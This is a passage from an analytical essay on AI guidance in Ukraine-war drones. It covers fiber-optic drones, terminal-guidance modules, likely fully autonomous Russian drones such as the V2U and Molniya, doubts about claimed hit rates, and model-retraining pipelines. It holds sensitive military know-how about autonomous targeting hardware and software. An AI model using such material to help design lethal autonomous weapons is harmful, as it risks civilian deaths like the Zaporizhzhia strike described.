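Ukraine's military received 374,000 fiber-optic drones through state contracts in 2025 and more than 92% as many in less than four months of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). But Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) quotes an officer in one National Guard unit as saying that direct state supply met at most a third of demand. By September 2026, fiber-optic models made up 70% of the drones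 the National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). A Ukrainian drone operator in Kharkiv Oblast said 90% of Russian attack drones in the area were fiber-optic, according to Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026).

Autonomous guidance spread anyway. Trench Art, a military news site, dates large-scale use of the technology to 2025 on FPV drones and 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. According to Chivers, NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules by the end of 2025, while CSIS counted 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in official purchases for 2024. Ukraine's military received about seven times as many fiber-optic drones in 2025 as NORDA had supplied modules, though other companies sell guidance too.

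So the cable became a very common answer to jamming, but it didn't replace terminal guidance. Jamming did help start the work on guidance, which NORDA's co-founder, Nazar Bigun, took up after pilots told him their success rates were falling. But jamming can't be the whole reason armies kept buying guidance once they had a cable that jammers couldn't affect. Guidance might have spread even faster without the cable, though nobody can observe that.

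### Where the cable falls short

The drone has to carry its cable, and every extra kilometer of it leaves less weight for the battery or the explosive. In CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields*, Samuel Bendett says that the extra bulk and lower speed also make the drones easier to shoot down. Ukrainian soldiers in the same article add that the drones are expensive and take a long time to prepare. DW's *Fiber-optic drones new twist to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2025) notes that the cable can also snag or be spotted.

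The range limit on fiber-optic drones has been rising. Gwara Media's operator said that Russian spools had grown from 20 or 30 km in 2025 to 50 km in 2026, and Kostiuk and colleagues mention reports of 65 km. But Ukraine's medium-range drones hit targets 30 to 100 km behind the front, and fiber-optic drones still can't reach the farthest of these. This probably helps explain why fixed-wing drones were the next to get AI guidance. Ukraine uses fiber optics and AI guidance side by side. Horowitz and colleagues describe both fiber-optic attack drones and the TFL-1, a terminal guidance system.

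A cable also doesn't solve the problem of fast targets, and trailing one would slow the interceptor down. If the video delay and the pilot's reaction time add up to 0.3 seconds, a propeller-driven Shahed moves about 15 m in that time and a jet at 600 km/h moves 50 m. A good pilot aims ahead, but that fails when the target turns. Onboard software can react sooner. AI-driven systems had destroyed dozens of Russian drones by June 2026, according to *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Low, 2026), a repost of a *New York Times* report by Maria Varenikova. Interceptors had destroyed over 3,500 by May, so if the counts are comparable, human pilots were still making nearly all of the interceptions.

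### Too few good pilots

Ukraine would be short of skilled pilots even without Russian jamming. A strategic update from LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign policy think tank at the London School of Economics, cites an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80% of a mission's success. It doesn't explain how the estimate was made, but Makarchuk's figures also suggest that skill matters, with success rates of 10% for novices and 30 to 50% for most units.

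An army can respond by training more people, as LSE IDEAS recommends for Europe. That takes time, and Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that armies can't shorten the training cycle, but developers hope that software can. A source in the Russian defense industry told the state news agency TASS that AI would cut pilot training by one to two months, the Institute for the Study of War reports. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* repeats a claim that AI targeting makes inexperienced operators up to four times more effective. A fourfold gain would raise Makarchuk's novices from 10% to 40%, about the level of an ordinary unit. Both claims are second-hand, and the average gain could be much smaller than the "up to" figure.

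A fiber-optic drone still needs one trained person for the whole flight, so it doesn't remove this bottleneck. The picture stays clear until impact, which helps a beginner, but the drone handles worse. The operator is also a target, as the Russian crew in Borysivka was. A plan reported by Defense One (2026) would spread operators across Kyiv, Lviv and cities abroad while the drone flies to its target automatically.

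### One person, many drones

Almost every FPV drone needs a pilot's full attention, and Chivers found that it often takes more than 20 minutes to get from launch to final approach. When many Russian soldiers advance at once, some escape before the next drone arrives. A crew would do better with several drones already waiting overhead.

Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, makes that possible. One pilot can launch dozens of drones, which fly to a chosen area and hover there without anyone steering them. In the training session Chivers watched, the plan was for pilots to then take over the drones and fly the attacks by hand. Kirichenko reports that Serhii Kupriienko, who runs the drone software company Swarmer, has said people could hardly manage 10 to 20 drones without automation. Kupriienko has a commercial interest in that claim, but it is hard to see how one person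 could steer 20 drones by hand.

Having one pilot control many drones pushes autonomy further than jamming does. With terminal guidance, the pilot has usually selected the target before losing the link. But if a pilot has 20 drones in the air and needs 15 seconds to approve each target, the last drone waits five minutes while its battery drains and its target drives away. Letting the software choose targets would remove the wait.

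Sources disagree on whether armies want full autonomy. Valle reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (June 2026) that pilots still flew the drones by hand as far as the target, and judged that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, told Chivers in 2025 that the government was trying to stimulate "every stage of autonomy".

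## How autonomous are the drones in use, and how much do they gain from it?

Most AI-guided drones in Ukraine still attack a target that a person has chosen, but by spring 2026 Russia had probably fielded at least one type that selects its own targets. Software that selects targets fails in different ways from software that guides a drone to a target a person has chosen.

### Following a target and finding one

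Once a pilot has marked a target such as a truck, the terminal guidance software stores what that patch of the camera picture looks like. In the next frame, the truck appears slightly shifted and larger. The software searches near the old position for the best match and moves the marker there, repeating this many times a second. The marker's position in the picture shows how far off course the drone is, and the flight controller, the small computer that sets the motor speeds, keeps correcting the course until the drone hits the truck.

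The best-known Ukrainian product of this kind is the TFL-1, a module from a Kyiv company called The Fourth Law. Litnarovych, in *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone*, reports that its software takes over for the last 500 meters, which take about 16 seconds at 70 miles an hour. A truck moving at 50 km/h travels about 220 meters in that time, so the drone has to follow the truck rather than aim at the spot where the pilot saw it.

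A tracker like this doesn't need to identify the object under the marker, because the pilot has already decided that it is worth attacking. It would follow an animal as well as it follows a truck.

Software that finds its own targets has to scan the whole image, decide which shapes are objects of interest, classify them and apply a rule to choose one, because no one has marked a target for it. Tracking software, which follows a target that has already been marked, typically fails by losing a truck or switching to a similar one parked beside it. A drone that searches for targets can mistake something else for a military truck, with no pilot watching to notice the error.

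Some software falls between the two, drawing boxes around possible targets and waiting for a person to confirm one. CSIS found that Ukrainian systems could recognize a target from an average of 1 km away in combat, up from 300 meters, and from 2 km in the best conditions.

The hardware for all this is cheap. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study of Russian long-range weapons by the open-source intelligence group Molfar Intelligence Institute and the technology news site AIN, compares the image-processing unit in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile, which weighs about 20 kg, with credit-card-sized computers that can now do the same job, such as the hobbyist's Raspberry Pi 4. The Kh-101 navigates by matching camera images to stored ones, as the American Tomahawk did in the 1980s. Similar hardware can keep a drone on a target that an operator has picked. Detecting and classifying targets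 requires a more powerful computer, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin module, which is also an ordinary civilian product.

Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN conclude that no technical obstacle remains to leaving the person out of the process. They are right that existing parts can carry out every step, but there is much less evidence on how well they do so.

### What each side flies

| System | What the software does | Who picks the target |
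|---|---|---|
| TFL-1 (Ukraine) | Steers the last 500 m | Pilot |
| Underdog (Ukraine) | Steers from up to 2 km away | Pilot |
| VGI-9 (Ukraine) | Follows vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h | Pilot |
| Bumblebee (Ukraine) | Picks out a target, locks on and attacks | Pilot, perhaps not always |
| Hornet (Ukraine) | Guides medium-range attacks on vehicles | Unclear |
| Lancet (Russia) | Newer versions reportedly hold a lock | Operator |
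| V2U (Russia) | Flies, searches and attacks without a radio link | Probably software |
| Molniya, AI version (Russia) | The same | Probably software |
| Geran-4 and Geran-5 (Russia) | Navigates by camera, and may also search for targets | Unclear |

The first three are add-on modules that drone makers build into their own models. The Fourth Law says over a dozen large Ukrainian manufacturers are integrating its technology, and the 58th Motorized Infantry Brigade has flown drones with the TFL-1 since March 2025. NORDA Dynamics makes Underdog. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, VGI-9 is the most widely used system, and The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100. In 2024, a Ukrainian pilot put the price of terminal guidance at $100 to $200, so the price seems to have fallen, though the two figures may describe different products.

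Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, owns Swift Beat, which makes the Bumblebee and the Hornet. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that the Bumblebee could work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). That could mean that the drone searches for targets alone, but it could equally describe what happened at Borysivka, where the pilot had chosen the building.

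The Hornet is one of a group of winged "middle-strike" drones that attack supply routes. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that such drones began hitting Russian convoys relentlessly in spring 2026, up to about 150 miles behind the front. Autonomy may give these drones a new ability rather than improve an existing one. Without a satellite link or a chain of relays, a long-range drone can normally attack only targets whose coordinates its crew knew before takeoff, but if it can recognize trucks, the crew can send it down a road to look for them.

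Choosing a target is easier for Ukraine's AI-guided interceptors than for drones that attack targets on the ground. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022, so there are few harmless aircraft for the software to mistake for a Geran.

The Lancet is the oldest Russian system in the table. It circles until its operator sees a target through its camera, so it has the same kind of autonomy as the TFL-1. The V2U and the newer Molniya may be more autonomous.

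### Has Russia fielded a fully autonomous weapon?

In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, CSIS researcher Bondar (2026) judges that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system, the V2U, in combat and keeps deploying it despite civilian casualties. A year earlier, CSIS had found full autonomy absent from the battlefield.

Three findings support this judgment. Ukrainian engineers who took apart intercepted V2Us found no components through which an operator could control them, but did find a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. The drones also behaved in combat as if nobody was steering them. They kept flying through jamming, picked their own targets and moved in groups, apparently by recognizing markings on one another.

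The missing radio is strong evidence that no person was in control at the moment of attack. It is little evidence that the drone chose its own target, since a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates has no operator either. The computer is evidence only of what the drone could do, so the evidence that it did choose has to come from its observed behavior. An observer can see a drone turn towards a vehicle but can't see whether the software compared it with others, or whether the crew had loaded a picture of that vehicle before launch. Bondar worked entirely from open sources, including over 150 Russian Telegram channels, and checked them in interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign specialists. Given this evidence, "likely" seems the right word.

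On July 1, the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov described a Molniya that had attacked a Ukrainian site with no control antenna, only a camera and a computer. The Molniya is a cheap winged drone that began as a volunteers' garage project. Beskrestnov had seen the same setup in the V2U and called its appearance in the Molniya a bad sign, according to InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026). Two days later Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, reported many such drones over the city and warned that conventional drone detectors might miss them. Many detectors work by picking up a drone's radio signals, which a drone without a radio link does not emit.

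On July 6 a Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians. Several outlets have summarized a New York Times investigation of the attack. Operators had directed the drone towards a particular place, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Ukrainian investigators also examined wreckage from other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) adds that they found a Jetson Orin module with unencrypted object-recognition code.

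Readable code is better evidence than anything published about the V2U because it can show which objects the software looked for and what it did after finding one. But all of this evidence comes from one side in the war, which has reason to portray Russian weapons as reckless. Outside engineers would need the code itself to check the conclusion.

The July 6 deaths may not have been the first of their kind. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, writes that the strike "may be the first case" of a Russian drone acting wholly on its software's decisions, but Bondar had written about civilian casualties from the V2U three months earlier. It is safer to call the July 6 strike the first such case that investigators have documented from the wreckage.

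If the Ukrainian analyses are right, both drones meet the US definition of an autonomous weapon system. Bondar describes Russia's achievement as "functional independence at the tactical edge", meaning that one drone can complete one attack alone. People still decide where to send it and what its software should look for.

### The drones over Kyiv

The attack of December 2, 2026 is harder to classify. Jet drones struck the center of Kyiv in daylight, damaging the National Opera House, the German Embassy and four apartment buildings. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports 29 drones and nine deaths, while The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026), published later that evening, reports 35 drones and ten deaths.

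Beskrestnov, by now an adviser to Zelensky, blamed a side effect of Ukraine's own defenses. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports that one jamming "dome" over Kyiv blocks satellite navigation and another blocks radio control. The drones that got through relied on onboard guidance and, in his account, hit the city more or less at random. He also said a Shahed that loses its link normally keeps searching for a target until its fuel runs out, but that Russia used a different program that day.

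This is a plausible account of how the drones flew without help, but it is weaker evidence that software selected what they hit. A drone may strike an apartment building because its software mistook the building for something else, or because it drifted off course while navigating to fixed coordinates by matching the ground below to stored images. Only the first case involves target selection by software, but both would look random to someone on the street.

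The parts inside the newer Gerans are consistent with both possibilities. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN say the Geran-4 and Geran-5 use a visual navigation module called Susanin, built on Raspberry Pi-class hardware, and they associate target classification with more powerful computers. They also cite Ukrainian intelligence reports of Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets. The Zaporizhzhia case was convincing because wreckage was examined, but neither NV nor UNITED24 Media mentions any examination of wreckage from December 2.

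According to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin counted 60 to 65 jet drones sent against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours and argued that Russia was using the city to calibrate its optical guidance. Daylight does suit an ordinary camera, but an attacker might also choose it because people are in the streets, so the timing alone can't show that Russia was running tests.

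### Do hit rates really rise to 75%?

The most quoted number on the value of autonomy comes from CSIS's 2025 paper. It puts the success rate of ordinary drones at around 10 to 20%, and that of drones with autonomous navigation, which in CSIS's usage includes the final approach, at around 70 to 80%. If true, this would change the arithmetic of an attack. When each drone hits with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one hit from n drones is

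1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Hit rate | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 22 |
| 15% | 6.7 | 15 |
| 20% | 5 | 11 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 2 |

At the midpoints of CSIS's ranges, two drones with guidance would do the work of 15 ordinary ones. Even if guidance made each drone 20% more expensive, the two would cost as much as 2.4 ordinary drones, or 84% less than the 15.

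Assuming that each drone succeeds or fails independently overstates the benefit of sending many drones, because fog or a strong jammer can defeat all of them at once. If bad weather makes one target in five unreachable, the chance of a hit can't rise above 80% however many drones a crew sends.

The larger doubt is about the hit rates themselves, which come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who have products to sell. CSIS also gives figures for the gain that don't quite agree. Going from 15 to 75% is a fivefold improvement, but CSIS also writes that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed. That fits only if ordinary drones were at the top of their range, near 20%. It also says that crews need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which would be nearly a sixfold gain.

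CSIS notes that precision "is not very high" and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius", not on a specific point. A drone that explodes beside a truck may therefore count as a success. A near miss may be enough against soldiers in the open, but an armored vehicle could well keep moving.

The apparent gain also depends on which flights people count. In a made-up example, 60 of 100 ordinary drones get close enough for the pilot to aim, and 15 hit. The hit rate is 15% of launches, or 25% of final approaches. With software that succeeds three times in four after lock-on, 45 of the same 60 would hit. Their maker could truthfully advertise 75%, but the rate per launch would be 45%, a threefold gain. Comparing 75% with the original 15% would make it look fivefold. CSIS's comparison could easily mix the two measures this way if an officer remembered lost drones and an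 engineer remembered lock-ons.

The pilots and targets may also differ. A crew with a few expensive guided drones will probably reserve them for clear days and for vehicles worth the money. If crews get guidance because they are already good, their skill will also improve the results. The low starting figure looks more like a beginner's, since Makarchuk estimated 30 to 50% for most units. A rise from 40% to 75% is less than a doubling, and would save a crew three drones per target instead of 13.

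Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, served for six months between late 2024 and early 2025 with a Ukrainian FPV team whose drones lacked such software. According to Axe, Jajcay arrived excited to work with a cutting-edge tool and left "a bit disillusioned", in part because jamming so easily cut the drones off from their pilots. His experience supports CSIS's explanation of why ordinary drones fail, but it isn't evidence for the 75% figure because his team didn't have the software. Axe believes that AI guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem.

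The Fourth Law's claim is vaguer than CSIS's and easier to believe. The company says the TFL-1 makes missions two to five times as likely to succeed and adds 10 to 20% to the cost. A starting success rate of 15% would then rise to between 30 and 75%.

At that price, the module would be worth buying even if its true effect were much smaller. A drone that costs 20% more breaks even if it hits 20% more often, or 18% of the time instead of 15%. The spread of such modules therefore shows that buyers expect some gain, but it is almost no evidence on whether the gain is as large as CSIS reported.

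A better test would give the same crews drones with and without the software in random order, and record every launch, including the ones that never reached a target. Ukraine already checks hundreds of thousands of strikes on video, but those records don't include misses, so they can't be used on their own to calculate a hit rate.

Autonomy may shorten training as well as improve hit rates. CSIS reports that soldiers learn to use autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual flying took many hours of practice. That could help an army short of pilots even if the software flew no better than an experienced person.

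### How many drones have the software?

In 2024, official purchases of AI-enhanced drones equaled about 0.5% of drone production. The most optimistic hopes for 2025 were that half of all drones would be AI-enhanced.

Ukraine very probably missed that goal. Even if it had made no more drones than the previous year's 2 million, equipping half of them would have taken a million modules. NORDA, one of the main suppliers, had delivered a little over 50,000 in total by the end of 2025, so Ukraine would have needed about 20 companies of that size.

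No comparably firm figure exists for late 2026, but other numbers help narrow the range. At Zelensky's rate of 10 million drones a year, equipping half of them would take 5 million modules. The Fourth Law said in 2025 that it could make "hundreds of thousands" of modules and drones a month. If that means 200,000, it could make 2.4 million a year, or 24% of current drone production. This is the company's claimed capacity, though, and armies may have bought far less.

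Kramer's 2026 estimate that nine in ten exploding-drone strikes fail puts a rough upper limit on the share of strikes made by guided drones. If the estimate is right and guided drones hit 75% of the time, as CSIS reported, they can make up at most about 13% of strikes, because at that share they would account for every hit. A higher share would mean that guidance works less well than CSIS reported or that Kramer's estimate is too pessimistic. This calculation only checks whether the claims are consistent and doesn't measure the actual share.

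This evidence is compatible with an AI-guided share anywhere from about 1% to a quarter, and I would guess it is in the lower half of that range. A count of drones also understates the software's importance. Ukraine builds tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year, well under 1% of its total drone output. If nearly all of them had AI guidance, the national share would hardly change, but the effect on Russian supply convoys would be noticeable.

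### Fog, decoys and moving trucks

CSIS lists problems that had slowed wider use by early 2025, including sensors that malfunction in harsh weather and difficulty tracking fast or camouflaged targets. Thermal cameras help in fog, but software trained on daylight images may need retraining to recognize a truck in thermal images.

Moving targets have become more manageable, at least on paper. VGI-9's limit of 80 km/h covers most vehicles on a damaged road, but speed is not the only major difficulty. A truck driving slowly behind a row of trees disappears from the picture for a second or two, and the tracker then has to determine whether the vehicle that emerges is the same truck.

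The evidence on decoys is mixed. CSIS writes that AI software can recognize decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but it also lists camouflaged targets among the software's weaknesses. Both can be true at different times. A model may learn to spot the wooden howitzers it has seen before and then fail on inflatable ones introduced a month later, so developers have to keep retraining it.

Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that an attacker with enough drones can make up for algorithms that are wrong 25% of the time. That holds when an error only wastes a drone, but the drone that fell short in Zaporizhzhia killed three people.

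### No swarms yet

CSIS defines a swarm as a group of drones that communicate, make decisions and adapt together. If one is shot down, the others divide its task among themselves without waiting for a person. In 2025 CSIS found only small experiments with swarms in Ukraine. The Fourth Law's five-stage plan begins with terminal guidance and includes swarming in the last stage.

Pasika launches many drones at once, but they aren't a swarm, because each hovers separately until somebody takes it over. The V2U comes closer, if Ukrainian analysts are right that the drones keep together by recognizing one another's markings. This method needs no radio, so nobody can jam it, but it carries very little information. A drone can see that its neighbor has turned left, but not that the neighbor has found a tank and needs help. Bondar accordingly calls the behavior "swarm-like".

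### The position that robots captured

In 2026 Zelensky announced that Ukraine had taken a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The Russian soldiers surrendered. According to The Decoder, Ukraine used seven types of ground robot, including the Ratel, the TerMIT and the Protector. These robots had also completed more than 22,000 missions along the front in the first three months of the year, about 240 a day.

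The announcement described where the soldiers were but didn't specify who was steering. Nobody has published a breakdown of which functions ran without a pilot. The best guide is CSIS's study of an earlier attack near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, in December 2024. Throughout that attack, people remotely controlled dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, using them to clear mines and fire on Russian positions before driving the surviving robots back.

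The 2026 operation was probably much the same, though some of the drones may have had terminal guidance. Ground robots are less autonomous than aircraft because they have to deal with mud, craters, ditches and wreckage, while aircraft fly through mostly empty air. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to work on autonomous navigation for ground robots.

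## How does combat experience get back into the software?

Soon after the invasion began in 2022, a team of Ukrainian volunteers collected footage from fixed cameras along main roads, marked the Russian vehicles in it and trained software to recognize them. According to CSIS, the software became much less useful once Russian forces left northern Ukraine and their columns stopped driving past the cameras. The new footage came from drones, which filmed vehicles from above, at many sizes and resolutions. The team, now called Avengers and part of the Ministry of Defence, had to build a system for repeatedly retraining its models.

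A crew can tell a drone maker in one conversation that an antenna is in the wrong place, but each improvement to a recognition model requires examples that somebody has to collect, label and test.

### From the camera to the next version

Suppose an FPV drone attacks a truck hidden under a net. Its camera sends video to the pilot, and a second drone often films from above. The attacking drone destroys itself, so only the recordings that reached the ground survive. The unit uploads them to Delta, the military's battle-management system, which combines reports from drones, sensors and people on one digital map.

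Somebody then has to mark and label the truck in the video. The ministry has too few people for this, so volunteers and private companies help. Avengers wrote common rules, covering details such as resolution and season, so that everyone labels the same things the same way. The labeled footage goes into a "universal military data set". A drone maker can ask for footage that matches its product's camera and usual altitude.

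The footage stays on government computers, where the companies train their models. Only the finished model leaves, in encrypted form, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*. Before a model leaves, Avengers can test it on a validation set that contains none of the training footage. If the two sets overlapped, a model could score well by memorizing pictures. For a tank detector, the validation set includes tanks in other colors, in bushes and under anti-drone nets.

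| Step | Documented time |
|---|---|
| Record the flight | Live |
| Upload the video | No time found |
| Check and label it | No time found |
| Collect enough examples of a new threat | About a week, for sound recordings |
| Retrain the model | No time found |
| Test it | No time found |
| Deliver the update | Remotely for listening stations, no time found for drones |

Zvook's one-week figure covers only the collection of recordings. A microphone network is also an easier case than drones, because its stations stay in one place while drones are spread among hundreds of units. But most attack drones fly only once, so a manufacturer can put new software on the next batch without updating the old ones. Drone software may well improve within weeks too, but Zvook's record can't establish that.

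Ukrainian officials quote much shorter times for *using* a model. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework* that Avengers took an average of 2.2 seconds to detect a piece of equipment in October 2025. Fast detection helps a crew looking for a target, but it doesn't show how recently the model was retrained.

### Delta, Avengers and Brave1

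Delta began as a project of the volunteer group Aerorozvidka, according to CEPA. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports that troops now add more than 8 million objects to Delta's map every month and that the system carries over 75,000 video streams a day (*The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*).

Avengers searches some of that video automatically. In late 2024 it was identifying up to 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence gives the newest figures, from August 2026, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. It reports that the system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of enemy targets in them. The 2024 figure is a number of objects and the 70% is a success rate, so comparing them can't show whether Avengers has improved.

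If the ministry counts streams the same way in both announcements, Avengers processes only about 4% of Delta's video. Limited computing power is one likely reason. CSIS found that the team reserved its analysis of recorded video for the hardest footage, such as blurry or high-altitude recordings, and left clear pictures from low-flying drones to people.

The ministry had also reported about 70% accuracy in October 2025, but for identifying individual pieces of equipment. Night detection was still in development then and was working by August 2026. Maintaining the same accuracy on harder footage would be an improvement, but the ministry hasn't explained how it calculated either number.

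Calculating the share of *all* targets detected requires knowing how many the software missed. If people count the targets using the same video, the count leaves out any that neither they nor the software spotted. The 70% figure also doesn't account for false alarms. A program that marks 70 of 100 trucks and mistakes 10 bushes for trucks has the same detection rate as one that marks 70 trucks and mistakes 700 bushes for trucks, but a crew would soon switch off the second program because of its false alarms.

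The innovation agency Brave1 gives developers two other kinds of feedback, the first of which is data. More than 100 companies train models in its Dataroom, according to *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Brave1 built the Dataroom with the American software company Palantir. It holds daylight and thermal images of Shaheds and other aerial targets in different weather. Foreign developers are also getting access to Ukrainian data, beginning at Avengers with British developers, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*.

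The second route is demand. Units earn points for confirmed strikes and spend them at the Brave1 Market, a website where soldiers can choose from more than 1,600 products and leave reviews, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. The ministry pays the manufacturer. About 95% of Ukraine's drone units use the scheme, which had delivered 181,000 items in 2026 when Euromaidan Press published *Ukraine's "points-for-kills" procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front*. A company whose orders fall can tell that crews prefer another drone, but often not why.

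Engineers talk to soldiers to learn why something went wrong. ZIR, which makes the terminal guidance kit, asks new pilots what gives them trouble and uses their answers to change the product. Palantir has a small team in Kyiv that adapts its software to needs at the front, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). When the American company Shield AI tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone in 2024, its engineers supported the Ukrainian crew in the field during a flight that found a Russian air defense battery. Talking to soldiers is probably the quickest way to find a design fault. But it is a poor way to collect thousands of labeled pictures, and an engineer who knows only a few brigades may assume that others have the same problems.

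### Why developers train small models

Software that tracks objects in live video has to analyze 30 or more frames a second, each with millions of pixels. On an expendable drone, it has to run on a cheap chip, so the model has to be small. Ukrainian developers start from open-source models that can already detect edges, shapes and common objects, so retraining one for military use takes far fewer images than training a model from scratch.

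Small models can also be more accurate. Avengers got better results from several specialized models, each for a particular kind of footage, than from one general model. Bondar, who wrote CSIS's studies of both countries, told Breaking Defense that the Ukrainians had first planned a "huge mega-platform" and slowly realized that small datasets were enough.

The computing needed to train a model is roughly the computing per image times the number of images processed. If a small model needs a tenth of the computing per image and a tenth of the images, it takes a hundredth of the total computing. This makes it practical for a team to retrain the model whenever conditions change.

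But a narrow model goes out of date sooner. Three cameras, four seasons and five sectors of the front make 60 combinations. Each combination doesn't need its own model, but a model trained on one may do badly on another.

### Why the models go out of date

Engineers call this problem *distribution shift*, meaning that the real conditions no longer resemble the training data. Suppose a model finds 90% of vehicles in the open but only 40% of those under nets. If a fifth of the vehicles are under nets, it finds

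(0.8 × 90%) + (0.2 × 40%) = 80%

If the enemy then puts nets over four fifths of them, it finds

(0.2 × 90%) + (0.8 × 40%) = 50%

Because the mix of vehicles has changed, the software now misses half of them instead of a fifth, even though it is as good as before at detecting each kind. It would still score 80% on an old validation set, so the team has to update the test as well as the model.

In Ukraine many conditions change at once. Snow covers fields that were green in the training images. A reconnaissance drone films a truck from high above, while an FPV drone films it from low and close, so footage from one may not be suitable for training the other. The type of camera also matters, Bondar told Breaking Defense. The fighting also differs by front. When she spoke, both armies were dug in around Bakhmut, while elsewhere small Russian squads were crossing open ground.

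The targets have changed too. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, says in The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) that Russia pulled vehicles back from the front because drones were destroying them, and relied more on small groups of infantry. A model that was excellent at recognizing tanks would have become less useful.

Changes made by an enemy are harder to prepare for than changes in the weather. Last January's images will help next January because winter conditions return, but Russian troops can replace a decoy when it stops working. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their models in response. If many of Avengers' 5 million labeled frames show tricks the enemy has dropped, the collection is less useful than one would expect from its size.

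A team could measure how much fresh combat data helps by training one model with the latest month's footage and another without it, then testing both on the following month's. The Ministry of Defence describes the gain in accuracy from real-world data as significant but gives no figure. In October 2025 it reported that updates to Avengers had reduced false detections and repeated alerts about stationary objects. Those sound like faults that users noticed and engineers then fixed, which is some evidence that the feedback loop works, but not of how well.

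### How Russia learns

Russia's way of learning from combat is only partly centralized, although Russia is often described as the more centralized of the two countries. In her April 2026 study, Bondar finds centralization mainly in AI policy. In February 2026, Vladimir Putin created a presidential commission on AI whose members include the defense minister and the head of the FSB, the security service. For drones, Bondar writes that volunteers and private engineers do the early experiments and the state pays to expand whatever has worked at the front.

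Her main example is the Molniya, the cheap winged drone that was first built in garages. Its builders worked closely with front-line users, and it was first reported in combat in May 2024. The government then financed more production and put the company Sudoplatov in charge of it. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version, compared with about 400 Lancets.

Private drone schools are another channel, because trainees test new equipment there at length and the schools pass the results to engineers. The schools also change their courses quickly and, in Bondar's account, adapt much faster than state training centers. The state chooses which designs to scale up and gives them money and factories, but it can leave a good design waiting, as it did with Barashkov's encrypted radio.

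A Russian company, Kronshtadt, has also designed a system called Mushtra-E for retraining the recognition models on military drones. It takes in new images, checks them, retrains the model and sends it back to the drones automatically. Kronshtadt offers versions for permanent airbases, units in the field and air force headquarters, and can link them in a network. Each user trains only on images from its own aircraft.

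This design handles data less centrally than Ukraine's. A unit with Mushtra-E could adapt to local terrain without sending secret images elsewhere, but it might see a new decoy only twice in a month. A national dataset could collect hundreds of examples, though many would come from places that look different. Mushtra-E is on offer, but Bondar doesn't show that Russian forces use it. She treats Kronshtadt as a cautionary example of a company that promised more than it delivered and was reportedly heading for bankruptcy by August 2025.

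ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, has a stronger record. It also sells drones that inspect pipelines and look for fires, and its military and civilian drones seem to share the same AI software. Bondar concludes that companies with both military and civilian customers do best in Russia because they have more varied data and more chances to retrain their models. This complicates the argument that combat improves the software, since some of the Lancet's improvement may have come from data collected during civilian work such as pipeline inspection.

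### The flights that leave no video

Fast feedback can still be misleading. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones. 40 lose their video link and miss, and 30 of the other 60 hit. Anyone who counts only the flights with complete video will record a hit rate of 50%, when the true rate is 30%.

The error can also make an improvement look like a setback. Suppose a better radio saves the link on 20 of the 40 lost flights. These are difficult flights close to jammers, so only five hit their targets.

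| | Old radio | New radio |
|---|---|---|
| Launches | 100 | 100 |
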